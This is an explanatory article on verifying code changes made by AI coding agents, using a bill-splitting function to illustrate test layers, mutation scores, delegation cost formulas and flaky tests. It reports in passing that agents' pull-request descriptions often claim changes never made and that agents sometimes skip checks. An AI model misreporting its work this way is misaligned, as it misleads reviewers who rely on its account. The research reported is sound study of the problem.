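# Making code changes by AI agents easy to verify: layered tests, acceptance tests, property tests and citations

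## What has to be checked when an agent changes code?

A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit a software project's files, run commands, look at the results and repeat these steps until it judges the task done. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot are widely used examples. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent produces a change, which is a set of edits to the codebase (all of the project's source code) proposed as one unit. The proposal is usually a pull request, which is a request to the project's maintainers to merge the edits into the official version. Its page shows the edits line by line beside a written description.

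Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub, a large site for hosting code, in September 2026, up from 17% in March. These are GitHub's own figures, as reported in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), and they put the September count at 110 million. Someone has to decide whether each of those changes is right. The time and expertise this takes is the verification cost. Whether delegating a change is worthwhile depends largely on how that compares with the time and expertise needed to make the change without an agent.

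### From request to merge

Suppose a team runs an app for sharing restaurant bills. A developer wants a function (a named piece of code that takes inputs and returns a result) called `split_bill(total_cents, n)`. It should return `n` shares in whole cents that add up to the total. The developer files this as an issue (an entry in the project's task list) and assigns it to an agent.

The agent first searches the codebase for related files and reads them. Then it edits, runs commands, and uses the output of each command to decide its next step. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, an agent asked to fix failing tests runs them, reads the error messages, finds and reads the relevant source files, edits them, and runs the tests again. The developer can interrupt at any point, or leave the agent working on a remote machine and come back later. The loop stops when the model judges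 the task complete or needs more information. At that point, in the words of Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the agent "hands back something it believes works", but nobody else has confirmed that it does.

One important check is whether the agent ran the code. The programmer Simon Willison writes in *First run the tests* that code nobody has executed works in production only by luck. He adds that existing tests in a project will almost certainly lead the agent to test its own edits.

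Automated checks come next, and some run before any person sees the result. GitHub's *Application card* for the Copilot agents describes a temporary machine where the agent can run the project's tests and linters (programs that flag style violations and suspicious patterns). The agent also scans its new code for security holes, leftover passwords, and outside libraries with known vulnerabilities. Then it opens a pull request and writes the description. It can write only to its own branch, a separate line of the code's history, so the official version stays unchanged. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that any checks the project requires before a merge still apply.

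Each automated check catches a different kind of mistake. According to Cursor's *Reviewing and testing code*, tests catch behaviour that has stopped working, type checking catches structural errors (such as passing text to a function that expects a number), and linting catches departures from the project's style.

Finally, someone accepts the change, asks for revisions, or rejects it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* states that in projects that require approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count, so someone else has to review it. Many projects have no such rule. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues which found that many AI-written pull requests get no review and that automated agents do a substantial part of the reviewing on the rest. People disagree about whether humans must still read the code.

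Whether an agent's pull request was merged or rejected does not reliably show whether the change was correct. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 717 closed agent pull requests from popular open-source projects to find the reasons for each decision. Of the 353 rejections, only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 31.2% were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplicating another change or being abandoned. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason. Of the 364 merges, 79.1% went through with no visible round of feedback and no correction by a reviewer. Those changes may have needed no correction, or reviewers may not have looked closely, and a merge rate does not show which.

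### Four questions inside one

"Is this change right?" bundles together several questions, and they call for different evidence.

**Does the change do what the developer asked for?** In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue for coding agents designed around their users. They treat verification as covering both explicit requirements and implicit constraints. The explicit requirements for `split_bill` are that it returns `n` shares, in whole cents, that add up to the bill. A function that charged the first of three diners 1000 cents and the others nothing would meet all of these. The developer never wrote "split it evenly", because any person would have understood that. GitHub warns that agent code may appear valid but still not reflect what the developer intended.

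**Does it break anything else?** Suppose the app already had a splitting function that returned dollars, and the agent replaced it with one that returns cents. The receipt page still expects dollars, so it now prints a share of $334 instead of $3.34. The change can be wrong even if the new function is correct. Tests of `split_bill` alone will miss this error, but older tests of the receipt page, if there are any, may catch it.

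**Can other people maintain it?** Code that works today may be hard to understand next year, or may repeat logic that already exists elsewhere in the codebase, and tests can pass despite the duplication. Google requires three approvals for a change, though one reviewer often gives them all. Another engineer confirms that the code is understandable and does what its author claims. An owner of that part of the codebase confirms that the code belongs there, considering among other things whether the team has the expertise to maintain it. Someone trained in the programming language's conventions confirms that the code follows them. Google considers it more important to check that a change is understandable, and will still make sense as the codebase grows, than just to check that it works.

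**Are the agent's statements about the change true?** A reviewer who is told "added `split_bill`, with tests for uneven totals" reads the edits differently from one who has to find out whether those tests exist. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) compared descriptions with edits in 23,247 pull requests from five agents. They scored each description on three signals: whether its length suits the size of the change, whether the agent edited the types of file it mentions, and whether the wording fits the type of task. By that score, 1.7% of the descriptions clearly mismatched the code, ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The researchers also sorted 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions by hand. The most common problem, at 45.4%, was that the description claimed changes the agent had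 not made.

The 1.7% is a rough figure. In a sample of 600 labelled by people, the score detected only 55% of the real mismatches, and about a quarter of those it flagged were false positives. It also can't detect subtle errors. A description could match the edits in length, file types and wording but still claim falsely that "the shares always add up to the total". Maintainers merged 28.3% of the flagged pull requests, compared with 80.0% of the rest, but that still meant merging 115 flagged ones.

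### What a test consists of

A specification is a statement of what the software should do, in prose or in executable form. The developer's request for `split_bill` is a short specification in prose.

An automated test is a small piece of code that calls the program with a known input and compares the result with an expected one. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, breaks a test into four parts: the input, the program, the output, and the oracle, which determines whether the output is correct. The oracle is the difficult part because it needs a source for what counts as correct. For example, if `split_bill` receives 1000 cents and 3 people and returns 333, 333 and 333, the output is wrong because the specification requires the shares to add up to 1000, and they add up to 999.

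Suppose someone writes the test by running the function and copying its output, so the expected result becomes 333, 333, 333. The test passes, but it will fail when somebody fixes the function. An oracle that takes its authority from the existing code, as Mughal and Bilal put it, catches later changes but not a bug that is already there. Even a specification may leave room for disagreement. One engineer may expect the odd cent to be charged to the first diner, another to whoever paid the bill. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) notes more generally that one engineer's or user's oracle may differ from another's.

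Tests differ in how much of the system they cover. *Testing Overview*, Adam Bender's chapter on testing at Google, distinguishes unit, integration and end-to-end tests by this scope. Acceptance tests and property tests are defined by what they check, and can have any scope.

| Kind of test | What it tests | Example in the bill app |
|---|---|---|
| Unit test | One function or similarly small part | Call `split_bill(1000, 3)` and compare the result |
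| Integration test | Several parts together | Split a bill and confirm that the database holds the same shares |
| End-to-end test | The whole running system | Open the app, type in a bill, read the amounts on the screen |
| Acceptance test | Behaviour that the person who asked would recognise as the thing they asked for | Three friends share a $10.00 bill and owe $3.34, $3.33 and $3.33 |
| Property test | A stated rule, on many generated inputs | For any total and any number of people, the shares add up to the total |

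A check can pass a wrong change (a false acceptance) or fail a correct one (a false rejection). *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) notes that an oracle can hardly rule out both at once, in either quantum or ordinary software engineering. A test of `split_bill` can easily produce a false rejection. If the test requires exactly 334, 333, 333 and the agent's function returns 333, 333, 334, it fails even though the answer satisfies the request. Someone then spends time on a fault that doesn't exist, or the agent reworks good code to suit the test. A false acceptance causes no trouble at first, but the bug later reaches the diners.

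### A wrong function that passes its test

Here is a version of the function that an agent might plausibly write, in the programming language Python:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, n):
    return [total_cents // n] * n
```

The `//` sign divides and throws away the remainder. Everyone gets the same share, `total_cents // n`, so 1000 cents among 3 people becomes 333 each and one cent disappears. With 7 people each pays 142 and six cents disappear. A correct version hands out the leftover cents one by one:

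```python
def split_bill(total_cents, n):
    share, left = divmod(total_cents, n)
    return [share + 1] * left + [share] * (n - left)
```

`divmod` returns the quotient and the remainder. For 1000 and 3 these are 333 and 1, so one person pays 334 and the other two pay 333.

Suppose the only test splits 900 cents among 3 people and expects 300, 300, 300. Both versions pass. The input is legitimate and the expected result is correct, but 900 divides evenly by 3, and the fault shows only when there is a remainder. With three people, two out of every three totals leave one.

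The faulty function's body has only one line, and the test executes it, so the function's code coverage (the share of its lines that tests execute) is 100%. Bender cautions that executing a line is different from verifying that it worked as expected.

Passing tests show only that the code produces the results somebody specified for the inputs they chose. A correct change must also handle every other input the function may receive, work with the rest of the codebase, and do what the developer intended. Cursor, which sells a coding agent, tells its users that passing tests do not guarantee working code, because the tests may check the wrong behaviour or the agent may have handled the ordinary case and overlooked unusual ones.

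Nobody writes tests for the tests, which is why Bender wants people to review them by hand. A machine can do part of that job by planting faults in the program on purpose, one at a time, and running the tests against each damaged copy. The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the tests detect:

mutation score = faults detected ÷ faults planted

If a tool plants 10 faults and the tests detect 7, the score is 70%.

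Suppose we plant three faults in the correct `split_bill`, one at a time: changing `share + 1` to `share`, `n - left` to `n`, and the second `[share]` to `[share + 1]`. The test splits 900 cents among 3, which leaves no leftover cents, so the first two faults don't change the output and the test passes. The third fault makes everyone pay 301 cents, so the test fails. The test's score is therefore one in three. If we add a test that splits 1000 cents among 3, the suite detects all three faults. The first fault makes the function behave exactly like the agent's faulty version.

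## When does handing a change to an agent save effort?

Handing a change to an agent saves effort when instructing the agent, checking its work and dealing with its mistakes take less time than making the change without it. A developer can estimate each of these times and combine them in a short formula.

Two changes to the bill-sharing app serve as examples. The larger one converts the whole app from dollars to whole cents, including the stored bills, the receipt page and the payment reminders. The smaller one covers only the `split_bill` function. A developer would need 120 minutes for the larger change and 30 for the smaller, including time to check their own work. All figures in this worked example are hypothetical.

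### The expected cost of one delegated change

| Symbol | Meaning | Larger change |
|---|---|---|
| b | Construction cost: making the change without delegating it | 120 minutes |
| d | Instructing the agent | 10 minutes |
| v | Verification cost: deciding whether the agent's change is right | 20 minutes |
| p | Chance that the agent's change is right | 0.7 |
| f | Share of wrong changes that the check accepts | varies |
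| L | Cost of accepting one wrong change | 600 minutes |

The developer always spends d + v. If the change is right, which happens with probability p, it passes the check and costs nothing more. If it is wrong, the check usually catches it, and the developer then makes the change by hand, for b minutes. But the check accepts a share f of the wrong changes. Somebody later spends L minutes on each of those, finding the bug, repairing it and refunding the diners it overcharged. Altogether:

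expected cost = d + v + (1 − p) × [(1 − f) × b + f × L]

With a perfect check f is zero, and the formula shrinks to d + v + (1 − p) × b. That is less than b when

d + v < p × b

The right-hand side is the average construction time that the agent saves. For the larger change, it is 0.7 × 120 = 84 minutes. Instructions take 10 minutes, so checking may take up to 74. For `split_bill`, the saving is only 21 minutes. If instructions also take 10 minutes, checking may take no more than 11, so a developer who spends 15 minutes reading the new function and its tests would have saved time by writing the function themselves.

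Delegating from one model to another also saves less on small tasks. In *Delegent* (2026), an expensive model hands part of its coding work to a small, cheap one. On tasks where the expensive model working alone makes fewer than 25 calls, delegating cut its cost to about 60% of the original, but raised it on 11% of them. On tasks of more than 200 calls, delegating cut the cost to about a quarter and never raised it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jain, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 writing code itself with Opus delegating to a small model. Working directly, Opus passed all 15 trials and cost less per verified success than the two delegated versions, which passed 12 and 14 of 15.

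*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI study of professional tasks from many occupations, also uses the perfect-check formula, with estimates from real work. An expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. The study took p to be the share of attempts that graders preferred to the expert's own work. For GPT-4o, p was 12.5%, so an expert who tried the model first and redid the failures would have worked at 0.87 times the normal speed. For GPT-5, p was 39%, and the expert would have worked at 1.12 times the normal speed.

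Those models are now old, and better ones have a higher p. But even if a model were always right, someone would still have to review its changes. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that if the expert reviewed every GPT-5 attempt and accepted them all, the work would go only about 3.6 times as fast. For the conversion to cents, the corresponding limit is 120 ÷ 30, or 4 times.

### What a weak check costs

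With a perfect check, delegating the larger change costs 66 minutes on average. If the check accepts one wrong change in ten, the cost is

10 + 20 + 0.3 × (0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 600) = 80.4 minutes

which is still well below 120. If the check accepts half of the wrong changes, the cost rises to 138 minutes, and the developer would have done better to work alone. The gain disappears once f passes 37.5%.

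The weak check looks better if L, which somebody bears later, is left out. It takes 48 minutes against 62.4 for the stronger one, because the developer rejects fewer changes and so rebuilds fewer. Lijo distinguishes this "stopwatch view" of time saved from a "ledger view" that also counts the errors. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) makes a similar point about the "verification tax", the cost of checking and rework divided by the cost of generating the change. It warns against simply minimising this tax, since a team can lower it by skipping tests.

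Few teams know L, the time lost to each error that gets through, so Lijo suggests calculating how large it would have to be before delegation stops saving time. With f at 0.1, the conversion saves 57.6 minutes per change and lets through three errors per hundred changes, so it saves time overall as long as L is below 1,920 minutes. With f at 0.5, the limit is 480 minutes. Lijo applies the same method to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave business consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without GPT-4, but their share of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct.

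Often the person who delegates doesn't bear L. A developer who never hears about the refunds counts only the 48 minutes and delegates, while the company bears the full 138. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict mathematically. Each worker in the model is well informed and carefully chooses what is best for them: doing the task by hand, delegating it unchecked, or delegating it with some amount of checking. A small change in the worker's skill or in the AI can change which option is best. A better AI can therefore lower the quality of the results, because people who are poor at checking may stop doing the work themselves.

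### How much checking is worth doing

So far v and f have been separate numbers, but a longer check usually catches more. Lijo links them with a rule from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects. If a mistake takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of still having missed it after v minutes is

f = e^(−v/κ)

Each extra minute of checking catches fewer errors than the one before, so at some point another minute takes more effort than it saves. For the conversion to cents, with κ = 5, that point comes after about 17 minutes. About 1% of the delegated changes are still released with errors.

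If the agent improves and p rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the best checking time falls to about 11 minutes, but 1% of changes are still wrong when released because the developer checks less. If the agent stays the same and better tests halve κ, the best checking time falls to about 10 minutes and the share of wrong changes also halves. In this model, making changes easier to check improves both speed and quality, while a better agent mainly improves speed until it is so reliable that checking is no longer worth the time. Lijo found that the exact figures shift under search rules other than the one assumed here.

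A checker also has to know roughly how often the agent is wrong. Lijo tested this by having an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check short financial briefs against company filings. The test planted a wrong figure in 30% of the drafts. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer looked up figures in every draft and let no error through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer looked up no figures in 29 of 40 drafts, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Under the time values in the prompt, the reduced checking saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes later. The experiment used one model with those time values written into its instructions, so it is weak evidence about people.

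### Retries, repairs and other omissions

The formula covers one attempt by the agent, but developers often ask for another. If every attempt has the same chance of success and the check is perfect, they need 1/p attempts on average, which take an expected time of (d + v)/p. For the larger change, that is 43 minutes instead of 66. The expected time is less than b under the same condition as before, d + v < p × b. Retrying therefore increases the time saved when delegation already saves time, and the time lost when it doesn't. *GDPval* shows both effects, with repeated attempts raising GPT-5's figure from 1.12 to 1.39 and cutting GPT-4o's from 0.87 to 0.46. *GDPval* notes that its calculation understates the models' usefulness, since a person would improve the instructions between attempts.

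The formula also assumes that the developer throws a rejected change away, but often only a few lines need fixing. If the repair takes 30 minutes instead of 120, the expected cost with a perfect check falls from 66 minutes to 39. False rejections raise the expected cost, because the developer redoes work that was already correct. If the check rejects one correct change in ten, this adds 8.4 minutes on average.

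A larger omission is that people make mistakes too, so a fair comparison counts the errors that get through on each route. Suppose one in twenty of the developer's own changes contains an error that adds 600 minutes of work. Working by hand then takes 150 minutes on average, slightly more than the 142.5 minutes for delegating with the weak check.

Finally, building something teaches the builder how it works, and the formula leaves out this benefit. In LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026), Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, points out that people understand code as they write it, but have to rebuild that understanding when they review machine-written code. The article also describes "cognitive debt", the computer scientist Margaret-Anne Storey's term for this loss. Osmani, in *comprehension debt*, adds that senior engineers used to review code faster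 than junior ones could write it, but with AI, junior engineers can produce code faster than senior ones can review it. If a developer skips rebuilding that understanding, the time saved is lost on the next change to the same code.

### Tasks that are easier to check than to do

Delegation works best when v is small compared with b. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei collected examples of how much this ratio varies. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Checking some data-processing programs is as much work as writing them, because the checker has to follow another person's code. Some things take far longer to check than to produce. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but testing whether it is healthy would take years.

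When checking a task takes as long as doing it, v equals b and the condition d + v < p × b cannot hold. Delegating the task then loses time however good the agent is, unless someone finds a quicker way to check the result.

In one of Wei's examples, a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works. A layperson can see whether a photo uploads, but finding out whether strangers can open private photos takes longer.

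Preparation can make a task easier to check. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a programming problem. Suppose checking a typical change to the bill app takes 60 minutes, and the team spends 300 minutes building a test harness (a set of tests and the tools to run them) that cuts this to 15. Each change then saves 45 minutes. The seventh change brings the total saved to 315 minutes, which is more than the team spent building the harness.

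This assumes that the quick check catches as many mistakes as the slow one did. In the example, each increase of ten percentage points in the share of wrong changes that the harness misses adds 14.4 minutes per change. An increase of 31 percentage points eliminates the saving.

Preparation can't help with every kind of difficulty. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into "easy" and "hard" to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, because tasks can be hard to verify in very different ways. Some checks only need more time or better tools. But testing can't settle who should pay a leftover cent, so somebody has to decide that before the change can be checked.

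According to Wei's "verifier's law", an AI is easier to train for a task if people agree on what a good answer is, and if the checks are fast, work on many answers at once, track quality closely and can rank one answer above another. If that is right, agents will tend to have a high p on tasks with a low v, and both favour delegation.

### Cost to implement and cost to verify

Practitioners often use a simpler version of this comparison. Clifford, in *Agentics*, published in June 2026, sorts tasks by the time and expertise needed to produce the code and the time and expertise needed to confirm that it is correct. Clifford is a co-founder of Nori, a company that sells AI tools to businesses. The four combinations lead to different advice:

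| | Low cost to verify | High cost to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost to implement** | The task is trivial, so any approach will do | Take part in every step, to build a detailed understanding |
| **High cost to implement** | Delegate freely | Danger: people keep retrying and hope |

GitHub's *The cost of saying yes has changed*, an essay by the engineer Dalia Abuadas, has good examples for the top row. Showing a field the system already stores is easy to write and review. Changing who may access what, or how long the system keeps data, may take only a few lines, but a reviewer has to think through all the consequences.

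Clifford likens the bottom right-hand corner to a slot machine. The work would take days or weeks by hand, while an agent might manage it in an hour, so even a small chance of success makes another try tempting. Suppose a change would take a developer a 40-hour week and the agent gets it right one time in ten. Then p × b is four hours, and delegating saves effort only if instructing the agent and checking its work together take less than four hours per attempt. For a change this complicated, they may well take longer.

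Checking less carefully can save time, but it lets more broken changes through. Out of every 100 attempts, 90 are wrong. If the check accepts a tenth of those, it passes 9 wrong changes along with the 10 right ones, so nearly half of the changes the developer accepts are broken.

Clifford's argument rests on experience, not measurements, and the page it appears on also advertises Nori's product. The framework also leaves out p, the probability that the agent gets the change right, which makes a large difference in the dangerous corner. If the agent gets the week-long change right nine times in ten and a thorough check takes eight hours, the expected effort is about 12 hours instead of 40. As agents improve, more of these tasks become worth delegating, provided that someone actually does the thorough check.

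Clifford rarely writes code by hand any more, so the alternative to delegating is now working alongside the agent and guiding each structural decision. If that cuts the conversion to cents from 120 minutes to 80, the time available for checking a delegated version falls from 74 minutes to 46.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) make a similar economic argument, also theoretical, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They sort all work by the cost of automating it and the cost of verifying it. They call work that is cheap to automate but unaffordable to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone", and argue that competition will push firms into it.

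A developer often can't tell in advance whether a task is small. Abuadas suggests letting the agent try and using its first patch to judge. The developer asks for the smallest possible change, with tests and a list of the files it touches. Four changed lines and a passing test mean the task was small. If the patch changes the code that handles logins, the task wasn't small, and the team has learned this in half an hour.

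### Verification debt

Skipping a check can make later checks harder. Suppose an agent adds tips to the bill app and stores them in dollars, and nobody looks closely. Whoever reviews the conversion to cents then has to learn how tips work before judging whether the conversion handles them. Clifford calls this burden verification debt. It grows with every feature a team ships without working on ways to check it, and the agent may copy the bad patterns into new code.

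Others use the term a little differently. Vogels used it in a 2025 keynote at Amazon's re:Invent conference to describe AI generating code faster than people can understand it, according to Chiang's summary in *Think in Context*. *Agentic Agile-V* (2026) uses it for the weak tests, hidden regressions (things that no longer work) and undocumented behaviour that build up when output grows faster than a team can verify it.

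If each neglected feature adds 5 minutes to the checking of later changes, after eleven of them the conversion to cents takes 75 minutes to check instead of 20. That is just over the limit of 74, so delegating the change no longer saves effort. In practice, the neglect would also slow down work by hand, so delegating might still save effort, but every change would take longer than before.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest measurement. It compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month, but the gain was gone after two months. Warnings from static analysis (tools that inspect code without running it) rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and these increases lasted. The study's statistical model links them to slower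 work later. Most of the adopters had started using Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, when agents were much weaker. The study supports the idea that hasty code slows a project down, but it didn't measure review time, so it doesn't show how much of the delay comes from checking.

### When agents build the checks

Agents can also write tests and checking tools, which reduces the work of preparation. Clifford describes adding nightly fuzzing (running a program on many random inputs to find failures) to a tool with about two extra hours of work, and says that such thorough testing would not have been worth the effort before. If an agent cuts the time to build the bill app's test harness from 300 minutes to 120, the harness makes up for that time by the third change instead of the seventh. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to similarly reduce the effort of formal proofs of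 correctness, which has been too great for most software.

In *Can agentic coding raise the quality bar?*, the software engineer Luca Palmieri gives several examples from his own work. He had long wanted a small program to track how much of a codebase uses "unsafe" Rust, which is code where the language can't guarantee correct use of memory. An agent reduced the work enough to make it worth building. He has also used agents to move pieces of C code into Rust, where automatic tools can check more of it. In another case, he had agents build three versions of a data structure so that he could measure which was best. He could trust the comparison because he already had a comprehensive set of tests.

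A checking tool is also a change that somebody has to verify, and an error in it raises f for every later change that relies on it. Someone also has to choose what the tool checks. Alperen Keles, who writes about software verification, doubts that any two people would come up with the same tests for the same system. If an agent tests only that the shares add up to the total, the function that charges one diner for everything will pass.

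## How do layers of automated tests divide the checking?

Each kind of automated check catches different mistakes, so teams run several, usually fastest first. An agent can then correct simple mistakes within seconds, and the slow tests run only on changes that have passed the quick ones. The times below are rough figures for a medium-sized project.

| Layer | Time | Who reads a failure first |
|---|---|---|
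| Type checks and linters | Seconds | The agent |
| Unit tests | Seconds to a minute or two | The agent |
| Integration tests | Minutes | The agent, then a developer if the agent gets stuck |
| End-to-end tests | Ten minutes to an hour | The agent or a developer |
| Long-running randomised tests | Hours | An engineer who sorts real faults from false alarms |
| Monitoring after release | Days | The engineer on call, or support staff |

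A developer can tell the agent to run the quick checks, but agents sometimes skip them. In *Patterns of validation*, Webster (2026) recommends hooks, which run the checks whenever the agent stops and send it the results.

### Five mistakes in one change

Suppose an agent converts the bill app from dollars to whole cents and makes five mistakes, each of which gets past a different layer.

Type checkers and linters catch structural and stylistic mistakes, and linters can also enforce a team's own rules. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team whose Codex agent wrote every line of a product, about a million lines. The team's linters restrict which parts of the code may depend on which others, and their error messages include repair instructions for the agent. But none of these tools checks the arithmetic. The version of `split_bill` that turns 1000 cents into 333, 333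 and 333 loses a cent, but it passes because it returns a list of whole numbers.

A unit test that splits 1000 cents among 3 people catches the lost cent, and its failure points to the function at fault. But unit tests can't show whether the parts work together. In the old app, the code that saves shares received dollars and multiplied them by 100. The agent leaves that multiplication in, so the app now saves a share of 334 cents as 33,400. The tests of `split_bill` pass, and so does the old test of the saving code, because it still supplies dollars.

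An integration test splits a bill, reads the shares back from the database and finds that the amounts are wrong. The agent has also renamed the server address that the Split button uses without updating the button, so pressing it on the real page does nothing. The test misses this bug because it calls the server directly.

An end-to-end test opens the page, presses the button and catches this. The failure shows only that no shares appeared, so the cause could be in the page, the server, the database or the test itself. Because end-to-end tests are slow and their failures are hard to diagnose, Bender suggests a mix of roughly 80% unit tests, 15% integration tests and 5% end-to-end tests. End-to-end tests also tend to follow a few fixed paths. In the converted app, if someone splits a bill, removes a diner and splits it again, the removed diner still gets charged. The end-to-end tests miss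 this bug because none of their paths includes those steps.

A randomised test that adds diners, removes them and splits bills in any order will eventually hit this fault, but it may need many inputs. If a fault affects 400 inputs in a million, 200 random inputs have about an 8% chance of revealing it, and 10,000 have a 98% chance. *Finding Bugs in a Coding Agent with Lightweight DST* (Wickström, 2025) describes building a randomised test for the core of the coding agent Amp, whose users had reported corrupted conversations and other problems that were almost impossible to reproduce by hand. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu favours replacing most hand-written tests with random ones, because a thousand different tests are more likely to find a bug than one test run a thousand times.

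Even a month of random testing would miss the agent's last mistake, because the real payment company refuses charges below 50 cents and the tests use a stand-in that accepts any amount. After release, failed payments appear in the logs and customers complain to support. A team can limit the harm with a canary release, which gives the new version to a small share of users first. Luu has built a pipeline in which an agent proposes a fix for each support ticket and tries to add tests that would find the bug, so that an earlier layer catches it next time.

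### How misses multiply

If three layers each miss 30% of faults and their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of faults get past all three. If they all miss the same faults, 30% get through, the same as with one layer. Using the formula from the previous section, with checking time held at 20 minutes, the conversion to cents takes about 70 minutes on average if the misses are independent and 109 if they are the same.

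Real layers fall somewhere in between. Suppose 10% of the faults escape every layer, perhaps because nobody thought of the situation, and each layer misses 30% of all faults, including those. If the layers miss the other faults independently, three layers together miss 11%. A fourth layer of the same sort lowers that only to 10.2%, so the team would do better to add a check that works differently.

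Research on N-version programming, in which several independently written programs do the same job and vote on the answer, provides evidence on how often misses coincide. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson found that programs by different people failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by agents, all of which had passed 200 random tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures involved difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three.

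Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found less benefit from voting across 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting gave less than 30% of the expected gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt.

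Both experiments compared programs, not tests, but whoever writes a test also has to interpret the specification. If an agent thinks leftover cents should disappear, it may write a function that drops them, a unit test that expects 333, 333, 333 and an end-to-end test that looks for $3.33 three times. Both tests would pass even though the change is wrong. Tests written by a person or another company's model are less likely to repeat the agent's mistake.

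A different oracle also helps. For example, a test that checks that the shares add up to the bill doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what each share should be. When the developers of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, had agents translate it from Zig into Rust, they could check the new code with their existing tests, which were written in a third language (Willison, 2026). The Rust compiler also rejects many of the memory errors that had troubled Bun, whether or not a test triggers them. Testing at a different level of the system adds further independence, since a test that reads the database can catch a mistake in saving that no test of `split_bill` could reach.

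### Tests that fail at random

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on exactly the same code. The cause may be a slow network, two processes finishing in an unexpected order, or data left over from another test. Even a low rate adds up. If each of 1,000 tests fails at random once in 1,000 runs, the chance that at least one fails in a given run of the whole suite is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

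To keep such false alarms below 5% of runs, each test could fail at random only about once in 20,000 runs.

Suppose one change in ten really breaks something and the suite always detects it. Out of 100 changes, 10 turn the suite red because they break something, and about 57 of the other 90 turn it red by chance, so about 85% of red runs are false alarms. Similarly, *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that 84% of transitions from pass to fail at Google involved a flaky test. Engineers sometimes dismissed a failure as flaky and later found that it was real. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites an industrial study in which flaky tests took up at least 2.5% of developers' productive time, and adds that the cost of rerunning the tests was negligible by comparison.

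Larger tests are more often flaky. Trunk quotes figures from Google's Jeff Listfield, in which 0.5% of small tests were flaky over a week, compared with 14% of large ones. This is another reason to test at the lowest level that can detect a fault.

The usual remedy is to run a failed test again. Google let teams mark a test as flaky, so that it reported a failure only after failing three times in a row. With the rates above, that would almost eliminate false alarms. But it also hides real faults that appear only some of the time. If two friends pressing Split at the same time corrupts the bill in half of all attempts, a test for that fault fails three times in a row only one time in eight. The rule also delays reports of real failures, since a 15-minute test takes 45 minutes to report one.

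It is better to catch flaky tests when they are added or changed. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) cites research showing that 85% of flaky tests were already flaky when developers first added or directly modified them. Running a new test 60 times gives about a 95% chance of exposing one that fails once in 20 runs, but a test that fails once in 1,000 runs would need about 3,000 repeats for the same chance. Agents' tests may need these repeated runs more than human-written tests do. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found code with unpredictable results, such as random values, in 5.2% of agent-written tests and 3.1% of human-written ones. Those figures come from scanning the code for risky patterns, so they don't show how often the tests fail.

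Flaky tests can also waste an agent's time. Webster warns of agents looping endlessly on a single failed test. An agent that mistakes a random failure for a real one may rewrite correct code. A failure can also be real but unrelated to the change, a problem that *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) examines. Running the failed test on the code without the change helps distinguish these cases.

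### A test that fails before the fix

The same comparison shows whether a bug fix works. Suppose diners report that their shares of a $10.00 bill add up to $9.99. The agent changes `split_bill` and adds a test that splits 900 cents among 3 people. This test passes on both the old and the new code, so it doesn't show whether the bug is fixed. A test that splits 1000 cents fails on the old code and passes on the new code, which shows that the test detects the reported bug and the change removes it, at least for this input. The test stays in the suite in case a later change brings the bug back.

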